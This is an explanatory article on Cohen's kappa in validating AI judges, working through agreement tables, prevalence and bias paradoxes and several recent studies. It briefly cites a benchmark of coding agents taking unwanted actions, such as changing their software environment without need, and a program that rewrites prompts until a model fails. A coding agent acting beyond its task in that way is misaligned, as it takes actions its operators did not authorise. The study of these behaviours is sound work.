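# Cohen's kappa in evaluator validation: high agreement, low kappa and systematic error

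## Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, computed from one table

Cohen's kappa measures how well two raters agree when they sort the same items into the same categories, such as two radiologists reading the same X-rays. Percentage agreement counts every match between them. Kappa subtracts the matches expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category, and divides the remainder by the most it could have been. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, and statisticians have extended it many times since. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews and criticises the variants.

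Researchers now also use kappa to check AI evaluators. They need verdicts on far more model outputs than people can read, so they use an automated judge, usually a language model whose prompt states the criterion. Before relying on the judge, they compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the same outputs, often reporting raw agreement and kappa. A judge can match the human verdicts on 90% of outputs and still have a kappa near 0.2, and readers of such a result often suspect that the judge is systematically stricter or more lenient than people.

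### Validation on a labelled sample

Validating a judge means measuring how closely its verdicts match human verdicts on the same items. In the usual procedure, described in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into one "gold" rating that serves as the human reference, and measure the judge's agreement with it. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) argues that a judge should not be trusted until it has been validated against human ratings.

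The judge is meant to save people from labelling every output, so its labels have to be compared with theirs on a sample. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) studies whether language models that write prediction code predict the quantity a decision calls for. A judge classified the statistical method in 5,040 responses; an author classified 216 of them by hand, and the two matched on 94.4%. When newer models came out, the researchers drew 105 more responses, covering every prompt condition and subject area for each of five models. They fixed that selection before they had any of the judge's output, because someone who has seen the verdicts can drift towards items that the judge handles well. They kept 45 deliberately hard cases in a separate sample, since agreement on hard cases is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary ones.

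A judge that agrees closely with the human reference can still be wrong, because the reference can be wrong too. *Reliability and measurement error*, a UCSF textbook chapter, opens by warning that two measurements can agree without either being right.

### The table and raw agreement

Many judges give one of two verdicts. A flag means that the output fails the criterion, and a pass means that it meets it. The flag is the positive class, the one that the evaluator exists to find. Suppose a judge and a human reference each give verdicts on 1,000 outputs, with these results:

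| | Human flags | Human passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | a = 16 | b = 96 | 112 |
| Judge passes | c = 4 | d = 884 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | n = 1,000 |

Cells a and d hold the agreements. The 96 outputs in cell b are strict errors, which the judge flags but the human reference passes. The 4 outputs in cell c are lenient errors, which the judge passes but the human reference flags.

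Raw agreement, written p_o for "observed", is the share of outputs on which the verdicts match:

p_o = (a + d) / n = (16 + 884) / 1,000 = 0.90

That is a good result by current standards. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported a judge's agreement with experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83.

A percentage like this is hard to interpret alone. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of University of York teaching notes, describes a 1990 study in which Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of doctors whether each of a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of doctors agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If the doctors had answered at random, with both answers equally likely, they would have agreed half the time. If each had answered "appropriate" at random in 80% of cases, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8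 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The lowest agreement, 60%, is above the first figure and below the second, so we can't tell whether it shows any shared judgement without knowing how often each doctor answered "appropriate".

### Chance agreement and kappa

Cohen's correction therefore starts from the two raters' flag rates, the share of items that each one flags:

- judge: (a + b) / n = 112 / 1,000 = 0.112
- human reference: (a + c) / n = 20 / 1,000 = 0.020

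The flag rate of the human reference is also called the base rate. Chance agreement, p_e for "expected", is the agreement that would result if both raters kept these rates but flagged independently of each other. Both would then flag 0.112 × 0.020 = 0.00224 of the outputs, and both would pass 0.888 × 0.980 = 0.87024 of them. The sum is

p_e = 0.00224 + 0.87024 = 0.872

Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most that there could have been:

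kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.900 − 0.872) / (1 − 0.872) = 0.0275 / 0.1275 = 0.22

(The last fraction uses the unrounded chance agreement, 0.87248.) In counts, independent verdicts would have matched on about 872 outputs and the real ones matched on 900. That is about 28 more, out of a possible 128. Multiplying the formula through by n² gives a shortcut that uses only the four cells:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] = 27,520 / 127,520 = 0.22

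Kappa can also be calculated from the disagreements, because 1 − kappa equals (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e). The judge and the human reference disagree on 10% of outputs, while independent raters with the same rates would disagree on 12.75%. The judge and the reference therefore disagree about 78% as often as independent raters would, which gives a kappa of about 0.22.

The word "chance" is misleading, because nobody supposes that the judge or the human raters are guessing. The UCSF chapter explains chance agreement with jelly beans. Two radiologists each read 200 X-rays, and the first calls 70 of them abnormal. She then gets a jar of 70 red beans and 130 green ones and draws one bean for each X-ray without looking, with red meaning abnormal. Her colleague does the same with a jar that matches his own totals. Chance agreement is their average agreement over many repetitions. For the table above,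 the judge's jar would hold 112 red beans and 888 green, and the human jar would hold 20 red and 980 green.

The jars remove any link between a verdict and the particular item but keep each rater's overall rate, and the two rates may differ. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, compare this baseline with a second one that also requires the raters to share a single rate. Cohen's kappa uses the first, so if a judge flags more often than people do, its higher rate enters the chance term. The UCSF text prefers the term "agreement expected from the marginals", meaning the row and column totals, because raters in a real study do not know these totals in advance and are not required to meet any fixed totals.

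The same raw agreement can therefore go with very different kappas. In one of the chapter's exercises, observed agreement is 90%, as in the table, but chance agreement is 60%, so kappa is 0.75.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa in a published study may depend on more than the chance correction. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language-model judges on three benchmarks. On one of them, MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute this to the chance correction and warn that "85% agreement" there means a kappa of about 0.48. But a judge on MT-Bench picks the better of two answers or calls a tie, and their raw agreement excludes the items that people called ties. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement on all items would give a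 kappa of 0.78. A good part of the gap probably comes from excluding the ties.

### The range of kappa and its labels

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as independent raters would, and negative when they agree less often than that. Landis and Koch give the lower limit as −p_e / (1 − p_e), the value of kappa when p_o is 0. Two raters who never agree on a two-way verdict cannot have a chance agreement above one half, so the floor for a table with two verdicts is −1. With the flag rates of the running table, the lowest possible kappa is −0.04, because the verdicts would still match on 868 outputs even if none of the judge's 112 flags overlapped with the 20 human ones.

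A kappa of zero, on the other hand, does occur in practice. On one criterion, whether a response describes its own code faithfully, the judge in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* matched the author's verdict on 102 of 105 responses, yet kappa was 0.000. The judge had passed every response and the author had flagged three. A judge that passes every response regardless of content would match the author on the same 102, so chance agreement is also 102/105 and observed agreement does not exceed it. On another criterion, the same judge matched the author on 104 of the same 105 responses, and kappa was 0.947.

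Most authors describe kappa values between 0 and 1 with adjectives from Landis and Koch. On their scale, agreement is "poor" when kappa is negative, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that.

Landis and Koch offered no data or argument for the cut-offs. They wanted consistent wording, called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", and thought them useful for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, had sorted the same patients' records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's formula gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30 for the two groups, both "fair". Landis and Koch used the row and column totals, not kappa, to test whether one neurologist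 diagnosed the disease more readily than the other, and found that the two differed.

Later authors set different thresholds for interpreting kappa. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who judged from dogs' eyes whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, with a kappa of 0.18. That is "slight" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale and "poor" on two other common scales. Thresholds also vary in work on judges. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 and places it below a 0.70 threshold for substantial agreement, although "substantial" starts at 0.61 on the Landis and Koch scale.

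Such a label also omits the flag rates that kappa depends on. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and human annotators and a kappa of 0.71, which is labelled "substantial". The judge in the running table has higher raw agreement, 90%, but its kappa of 0.22 is labelled only "fair". The two figures for *EUDAIMONIA* imply a chance agreement of about 0.54, compared with 0.87 in the table. The same paper reports that pairs of human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. This comparison is more useful than the label because it shows that the judge came close to human agreement on the same task.

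### Sensitivity, specificity and two possible causes

Two further numbers from the table treat the human reference as the correct answer. Sensitivity is the share of human-flagged outputs that the judge also flags, and specificity is the share of human-passed outputs that the judge also passes:

- sensitivity = a / (a + c) = 16 / 20 = 0.80
- specificity = d / (b + d) = 884 / 980 = 0.90

Kappa treats the two raters alike. If b and c are exchanged, so that the judge makes 4 strict errors and 96 lenient ones, raw agreement and kappa do not change, but sensitivity drops to 0.14 and specificity rises above 0.99. Sensitivity and specificity distinguish the two kinds of error only if the reference can be trusted. The UCSF chapter describes a study in which some observers examined seriously ill children at the bedside and others watched over a video call. The study did not use sensitivity and specificity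 because they would have counted every disagreement as a mistake by the person on the video call. It instead measured agreement between pairs of bedside observers and found kappas of 0.6 to 0.8, the same range as between bedside and video observers.

So the same judge flags 80% of the outputs people flag, passes 90% of those they pass, and agrees with them on 90% of outputs overall, but its kappa is only 0.22. Two things could be lowering kappa. People flag only 2% of outputs, and the judge flags more than five times as many as they do.

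Published validations attribute low kappa sometimes to imbalanced labels and sometimes to systematic differences between the judge and the human raters. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* attributes its kappa of zero to highly imbalanced labels, but a judge that passes everything is also as lenient as possible. *EJAI* (2026), a paper on a civic AI system for environmental-justice questions about data centres, attributes its agreement figures largely to judges whose label rates differ from the raters', with GPT-4o more lenient and GPT-6 Astra stricter. The citation study reports 80.4% agreement and traces the shortfall in kappa to two bibliographic fields on which the judge was consistently harsher than the human annotator. Without those fields, kappa rises from 0.67 to 0.84. This rise is weaker evidence of systematic error than it seems, because leaving out the fields with the most disagreement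 would raise kappa whatever the direction of the errors.

None of these studies varies one factor while holding the other constant, so they cannot show whether the kappa of 0.22 in the table above is low because the judge is strict, because flags are rare, or for both reasons.

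## Why kappa is low when one verdict is rare

Rare flags alone can produce a low kappa. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how this happens in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 1990. When two raters both use one verdict for nearly every item, they can agree on most items and still have a kappa near zero. Feinstein and Cicchetti called this the first of two paradoxes. The second is that kappa can rise when the raters' totals differ.

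Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through examples of 100 items each, in which raters A and B answer yes or no. Four of them are enough to show the effect:

| Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
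| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The top two rows have 15 disagreements each, but kappa is less than half as large in the row where most agreements are on "yes". The bottom two rows differ only in that five shared "no" verdicts become shared "yes" verdicts, which leaves raw agreement at 90% but lowers kappa from 0.44 to below zero.

Kappa can be low when one verdict is rare because the raters would agree on most items by chance. If both raters give one verdict to a share q of the items, independent raters with those rates would agree on q² + (1 − q)² of them. That is 50% when q is 0.5, 82% when it is 0.9 and 90.5% when it is 0.95, so the number of disagreements expected by chance in 100 items falls from 50 to 18 to 9.5. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreements. Ten disagreements in 100 items therefore give a kappa of 0.80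 when q is 0.5 and about −0.05 when q is 0.95.

### Positive agreement

Most outputs in a typical evaluation are easy passes. To see what they add to kappa, keep the 16 joint flags and the 100 errors of the running table and change only d, the number of outputs that both raters pass:

| Joint passes (d) | Outputs (n) | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 216 | 53.7% | 48.5% | 0.10 |
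| 400 | 516 | 80.6% | 76.1% | 0.19 |
| 884 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 87.2% | 0.22 |
| 9,884 | 10,000 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 0.24 |

Between the last two rows, 9,000 extra joint passes lift raw agreement from 90% to 99% and kappa from 0.22 to 0.24. Further passes would add almost nothing. In the shortcut formula for kappa, the numerator is 2(ad − bc) and the denominator is (a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d). When d is very large, the terms without d no longer matter, and what remains is 2ad / [(a + b)d + (a + c)d]. The d cancels:

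kappa → 2a / (2a + b + c) = 32 / 132 = 0.24

This limit is called positive agreement. The judge gave 112 flags and the human reference gave 20, and 32 of those 132 flags (16 from each) match a flag from the other rater, so positive agreement is 32 / 132, or 0.24. Negative agreement is the same calculation for passes, 2d / (2d + b + c), which is 1,768 / 1,868, or 0.95, in the running table. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting the two separately to address the paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala liken them to sensitivity and specificity, although neither positive nor negative agreement assumes that one of the raters is correct.

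*Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives the same limit for tables in which one of the two kinds of error never occurs. Kappa is always below positive agreement because its formula subtracts bc from the numerator and adds terms to the denominator. When flags are rare, the gap is usually small, so a low kappa mostly means that the raters seldom flagged the same outputs.

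### The same judge at different base rates

The judge in the running table flags 80% of the outputs that people flag and passes 90% of those they pass. If it kept those two rates while the share of bad outputs changed, the results would be:

| Base rate | Judge's flag rate | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.2% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 0.22 |
| 5% | 13.3% | 89.7% | 83.0% | 0.39 |
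| 10% | 16.8% | 89.2% | 76.5% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 23.8% | 88.2% | 65.7% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 44.9% | 85.1% | 50.0% | 0.70 |

Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of good ones (its specificity). As the base rate of bad outputs rises from 2% to 50%, raw agreement falls by five points while kappa more than triples. Raw agreement falls because the judge is better at passing good outputs than at flagging bad ones, and the sample now contains more bad ones. Kappa rises because chance agreement falls much faster than raw agreement. At a base rate of 50%, chance agreement is one half whatever the judge's flag rate, and raw agreement is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Kappa therefore reduces to sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.70 for this judge. Kappa changes most at low base rates, dropping by only 0.05 between 50% and 20% but by 0.18 between 5%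 and 2%.

This comparison holds the judge's two rates fixed, but its flag rate relative to the human one changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 2% the judge flags more than five times as often as people do, and at 50% it flags slightly less often. Kowalska and colleagues avoid that complication with their data on dogs' eyes, where two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes and kappa was 0.18. The examiners agreed on yes to breeding for 52 of those eyes and on no for one. When Kowalska and colleagues changed that split to 27 and 26 and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

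The same change works on the running table. With 450 joint flags, 450 joint passes and the same 96 strict and 4 lenient errors, raw agreement is still 90% but kappa is 0.80. Making joint flags rare, with the errors unchanged, is therefore enough to lower kappa from 0.80 to 0.22.

### High agreement and low kappa in recent studies

Four studies from 2026 report this combination, and their published figures often reveal how few rare verdicts the raters shared.

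Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, describes a program that rewrites prompts until a target model fails. Khandelwal deliberately chose a weak target, Llama 3.1 8B, so passes were rare. Three larger language models judged the responses. Khandelwal had no human verdicts, so compared the judges with each other. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of responses, with kappas between −0.05 and −0.11.

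The paper gives the number of responses as 45, but its percentages fit 30. One judge passed one response and the other two passed three each, which the paper reports as 3% and 10%. Agreement of 87% and 80% would be 26 and 24 responses out of 30. The figures probably come from the project's initial pilot of 30 prompts. With 30 responses, no two judges passed the same one, because the judge with one pass disagreed with each of the others on four responses, and those two disagreed with each other on six. The conclusion would still hold with 45 responses, since kappa would also be negative if no two judges passed the same response.

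The sample appears to contain only the final response for each prompt, which the panel had confirmed as a failure, so it could not have included a response that all three judges passed. Khandelwal treats the near-zero kappa as a sign of skewed labels and finds it more useful to look at where the judges disagreed. They never disagreed on reasoning prompts, but did so twice on prompts about using tools and five times on prompts with detailed instructions.

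Human experts show the same pattern. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases, with a kappa of 0.28. They agreed on whether it came with enough evidence in 88.0% of 583 cases, with a kappa of 0.12.

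The second pair of figures implies a chance agreement of about 0.86, so the two scientists can have agreed on "not enough evidence" for at most about 8 criticisms, and they disagreed on about 70. Kim and colleagues attribute the low values to the kappa paradox and rely mainly on another statistic, Gwet's AC1. The scientists' raw agreement is high because both judged that nearly all the criticisms had enough evidence. It is weak evidence that scientists can agree on which ones did not.

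Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Misbehavior*, did compare judges with people. They built a benchmark of unwanted actions by coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. Three annotators labelled 200 agent runs, the majority verdict served as the human reference, and three language models judged the same runs. One question was whether the agent had changed its software environment without needing to:

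| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 |

If violations were the rare verdict, as Do and colleagues report, only one set of counts fits all six figures. The human reference contained one flag among the 200 runs, and none of the three judges flagged that run. They flagged 3, 14 and 51 others. Do and colleagues attribute the negative kappas to the prevalence of the common label, and one flag is too few to tell whether a judge can spot a violation. The sample does contain evidence about false alarms, however. Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose as the benchmark's main judge, flagged 14 runs that the human majority did not.

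In the largest of the four studies, the "raters" are models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, asked the models for product recommendations and collected 7,763 prompt-brand combinations in which neither provider recommended the brand. For each provider, they recorded whether the brand never came up, came up in the search but not in the answer, or appeared in the answer without being recommended. The two providers matched on 95.1% of the combinations, but chance agreement was 93.0%, so kappa was 0.29.

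In 7,313 combinations, the brand never came up for either provider. Of the other 450, the providers matched on 67, or 15%. Calculating positive agreement separately for each category gives 0.98 for brands that never came up, 0.13 for brands that appeared only in the search and 0.38 for brands that the answer mentioned. Jack and colleagues call kappa "more honest" than raw agreement.

The main argument rests instead on agreement rising steadily as brands become more obscure, from 81% for category leaders to 99.6% for regional companies. This is weaker support than it seems, because raw agreement rises whenever one category becomes more dominant. The share of combinations in which neither provider ever mentioned the brand also rises, from 77% to 99.6%. The trend is therefore good evidence that both providers overlook obscure brands, but not that they handle the remaining cases alike.

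### A gap that rarity does not explain

Raw agreement can also far exceed kappa for reasons other than a rare verdict. Norman and colleagues call the difference "kappa deflation". Across their 21 judges, it averages 38.6 points on MT-Bench; 23.7 on JudgeBench, whose items have a correct answer; and 10.2 on RewardBench, where people had marked one of two responses as better. They attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, which they believe raise chance agreement.

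Balance has the opposite effect. For raters with the same totals, chance agreement is lowest when all verdicts are equally common, at one half for two verdicts and one third for three. The gap itself has a simple formula:

p_o − kappa = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

Norman and colleagues give a chance agreement of one third for MT-Bench. At that level, kappa is lower than agreement by half the disagreement rate, or 7.5 points for a judge with 85% agreement. Their best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of 0.69, which is impossible if the three verdicts are close to balanced.

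The likely explanation is that raw agreement leaves out ties and kappa does not. The paper does not state how kappa treats ties, but it describes the MT-Bench labels as three-way and compares each judge with the full set of human labels. Suppose people called 19% of the comparisons ties, and a judge never called a tie, chose each answer half the time and matched people on 85% of the other comparisons. It would match them on 69% of all comparisons, chance agreement would be 40.5%, and kappa would be 0.48, the value the paper gives for "85% agreement".

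On the other two benchmarks, the formula uses a chance agreement of one half, so the gap between agreement and kappa equals the disagreement rate. The judges disagree with the labels on about 9% of RewardBench items and 21% of JudgeBench items on average, close to the reported gaps of 10.2 and 23.7 points. The gap is larger on JudgeBench mainly because the judges make more mistakes there. The warning that 85% agreement means a kappa of 0.48 therefore applies almost only to MT-Bench with ties counted this way.

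Norman and colleagues' study contains one extreme case of the first paradox. RewardBench's standard loading code puts the better response first every time, so the correct verdict is "A" on every item. They note that kappa is then 0.000 for every judge, however accurate, because observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the judge's rate of answering "A". When they shuffled the order at random, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

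### Defect or correct result

Statisticians and clinical researchers disagree about whether the fall in kappa is a fault of the statistic. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) argue in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that it is. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. On whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84.2% but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues call such values biased and recommend always using AC1, which was 0.88 for this question. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) also side with the critics in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*.

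Some critics of kappa object to its chance term. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that raters may give most items the same verdict because they correctly recognise that most items deserve it, and kappa cannot account for that expertise. Cohen's baseline also unrealistically assumes that raters always guess. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives a version of the objection from Gwet, who developed AC1, that the chance term should capture only chance agreement but includes every rating, even those the raters made knowingly.

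Werner Vach defended kappa in a 2005 article titled *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. One reason to agree with him is that kappa is 0 for a judge that passes every output. On the running sample, such a judge would match the human reference on 980 of 1,000 outputs, eight percentage points more than the real judge, even though the real judge has the higher kappa, 0.22.

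A low kappa is the right result when evaluators cannot tell the rare category from the common one, and the data that Zec and colleagues present as a failure of kappa also fit this defence. One of their evaluators classified all 57 trials as randomising individuals, while the other two found 4 and 6 community trials. On another question, the type of trial design, agreement was 71.9% and kappa was 0.23. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

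Skewed labels also don't force kappa down. Do and colleagues asked whether each agent had read the files it needed and no others, and their figures imply that people gave the rarer verdict to about one run in seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each matched people on 85.0% of runs, but their kappas were 0.08 and −0.01, so they barely distinguished the two kinds of run. Gemini 3 Flash matched people on 96.5% of runs, with a kappa of 0.85.

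A low kappa on rare cases also has practical consequences. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, an epidemiological article, relates kappa to the odds ratio, a common measure of how strongly an exposure and a disease are associated. Measurement errors pull the ratio towards no association, and under certain conditions kappa indicates how far the ratio remains unbiased. The equivalent concern for an AI judge is how often people support its flags. In the running table, they support 16 of the judge's 112 flags, or one in seven. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a base rate of 50%, they would support about 400 of 449.

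As the RewardBench zeros show, the critics are right that kappa depends on the sample as well as on the judge. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the judge is poor, and two kappas from samples with different base rates are not comparable. But the defenders are right that 0.22 accurately measures how little the judge and the human raters agreed, beyond chance, on these 1,000 outputs. Positive agreement of 0.24 for flags and negative agreement of 0.95 for passes show this more plainly. Neither depends on which rater made the unmatched flags, because both formulas use b and c only as the sum b + c. If the joint flags and passes stayed the same, a hundred strict errors, a hundred lenient ones or any mixture totalling a hundred would give the same two figures.

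## What happens to kappa when one rater is stricter

Kappa, unlike positive and negative agreement, does depend on how the errors divide between the two raters. The running table has 16 joint flags, 884 joint passes and 100 errors. Keeping the joint verdicts and dividing the errors in three different ways gives:

| Strict errors (b) | Lenient errors (c) | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
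|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 90% | 87.7% | 0.189 |
| 96 | 4 | 90% | 87.2% | 0.216 |
| 100 | 0 | 90% | 87.2% | 0.221 |

Every row of this table has 100 errors, and kappa is higher when those errors are one-sided. The kappa of 0.22 would be even lower if strict and lenient errors balanced. The judge's strictness could still be responsible for the low kappa, because a judge that becomes stricter usually makes a different number of errors.

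### Kappa in terms of agreement, prevalence and bias

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin accounted for this effect in 1993 by rewriting kappa in terms of raw agreement and two further quantities. The online study notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* reproduce their derivation. The prevalence index compares the two kinds of agreement, and the bias index compares the two kinds of error:

PI = (a − d) / n

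BI = (b − c) / n

PI is 0 when the raters agree on as many flags as passes, and it approaches −1 when they both pass nearly everything. BI is the judge's flag rate minus the human flag rate, so it is positive when the judge flags more often than people do and negative when it flags less often. In the running table, PI is (16 − 884) / 1,000 = −0.868 and BI is (96 − 4) / 1,000 = 0.112 − 0.020 = 0.092.

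The flag rates add up to (2a + b + c) / n, which equals 1 + PI because the four cells sum to n. Their difference is BI. It follows that

judge's flag rate = (1 + PI + BI) / 2

base rate = (1 + PI − BI) / 2

Chance agreement is the product of the two flag rates plus the product of the two pass rates:

p_e = [(1 + PI)² − BI²] / 4 + [(1 − PI)² − BI²] / 4 = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2

Putting this into the definition of kappa gives Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's formula:

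kappa = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For the running table, that is (0.8 − 0.753 + 0.008) / (1 − 0.753 + 0.008) = 0.055 / 0.255 = 0.216. The role of each term is easier to see in the shortfall from perfect agreement:

1 − kappa = 2(1 − p_o) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

A PI further from zero shrinks the denominator and lowers kappa, which is the paradox of rare verdicts. A BI further from zero increases the denominator and raises kappa. Because BI is squared, kappa is the same whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the other rater, as long as PI is fixed.

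Byrt, Bishop and Carlin call the terms "conceptually distinct and independent components". In the algebra, each can vary while the others stay the same, except that the size of BI cannot exceed the share of errors, 1 − p_o. But the two flag rates add up to 1 + PI, so the "prevalence" index depends on the judge as well as on the outputs. When a real judge becomes stricter, PI and BI change together, and raw agreement usually changes too.

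### The second paradox

Kappa can be higher when the raters' "yes" totals differ than when they match, which is Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox. Two 100-item examples from Shankar and Bangdiwala show this. In both, the raters agree on "yes" for 40 items and "no" for 20, so raw agreement is 60% and PI is 0.20. When the 40 disagreements split 20 to 20, each rater says "yes" to 60 items and kappa is 0.17. When they split 35 to 5, one rater says "yes" to 75 items and the other to 45, and kappa is 0.24.

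Another of their comparisons shows a much larger difference in kappa, but most of it comes from a change in PI. At 90% agreement, a table with 5 disagreements on each side has a kappa of 0.44, and one with all 10 on the same side has a kappa of 0.74. The verdicts the raters agree on also differ, split 85 and 5 in the first table and 70 and 20 in the second. PI therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.50, which alone would raise kappa to 0.733. The one-sided disagreements add only 0.004.

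Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, gives an example in which changes in prevalence and bias contribute equally to a rise in kappa. Raters A and B agree on 60 of 100 subjects in each of two experiments. In the first, A classifies 70 subjects as positive and B classifies 60, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, A classifies 30 as positive and B classifies 60, and kappa is 0.26. Gwet expects most researchers to want the higher kappa in the first experiment, where the raters' positive rates are similar. The prevalence index (PI) changes from 0.30 to −0.10, and the bias index (BI), taken as B's positive rate minus A's, changes from −0.10 to 0.30. Either change alone would raise kappa from 0.13 to 0.20.

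In *A Formal Proof of a Paradox Associated with Cohen's Kappa*, Warrens (2010) proved that the paradox holds for any number of categories. The paper's keywords include the rearrangement inequality, under which the sum of the products of two paired lists of numbers is largest when both lists are in the same order. Chance agreement is such a sum, with one product per category. In Gwet's experiments, rater B uses the two categories at rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and rater A uses them at 0.7 and 0.3 or the reverse. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if both raters use the same category more often, and 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46 if they prefer different ones. With raw agreement fixed, lower chance agreement gives a higher kappa.

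Two raters who classify 60 and 70 of 100 subjects as positive can agree on at most 90. Two who classify 60 and 30 as positive can agree on at most 70. If both pairs agree on 60, the second pair comes much closer to its maximum, so there is a reasonable case for giving it the higher kappa. Kappa is therefore a sensible measure of how closely the verdicts are linked, given how often each rater uses each category, but not of whether one rater could replace the other. For that purpose, the difference in rates is part of the disagreement.

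### Scott's pi and the contribution of bias

An older statistic treats the difference in rates as disagreement. William Scott proposed it in 1955, five years before Cohen's kappa, and it has the same form except that its chance term uses the average of the two flag rates. For the running table, the average is (0.112 + 0.020) / 2 = 0.066, so

chance agreement = 0.066² + 0.934² = 0.877

pi = (0.900 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877) = 0.189

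This is exactly the kappa of a table with 50 strict and 50 lenient errors. Averaging the rates has the same effect as giving each rater half of the errors, which is how Byrt, Bishop and Carlin define their "bias-adjusted kappa". In the formula, it amounts to setting BI to zero:

pi = (2p_o − 1 − PI²) / (1 − PI²)

The difference between kappa and pi, here 0.027, therefore comes from bias alone. Kappa is larger than pi unless the raters' flag rates are equal, in which case the two coefficients are equal.

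Cohen objected to averaging the two raters' rates of positive verdicts because, as *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement* explains, combining their data removes any difference in how they rate. Gwet defends Scott's pi against the related criticism that it assumes both raters have the same rate. Gwet interprets the average as the probability that a randomly chosen rater gives a randomly chosen subject the positive verdict, which makes sense even if the two rates differ.

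Gwet also varied the raters' positive rates while keeping raw agreement at 80%. When the two rates average 10%, pi is −0.11 whatever the individual rates are. Kappa rises as the rates diverge, from −0.11 when both are 10% to −0.08 when they are 5% and 15%, and to 0 when they are 0% and 20%.

Bias can raise kappa only a little when raw agreement is high. At 90% agreement, BI is at most 0.10, and the chance agreement of kappa and pi differs by BI² / 2, or half a percentage point at most. The difference matters more when agreement is lower. The judges that Do and colleagues tested on unnecessary changes to a coding agent's environment provide a real example, with error counts inferred from the published figures:

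| Judge | Strict errors | Lenient errors | Kappa | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
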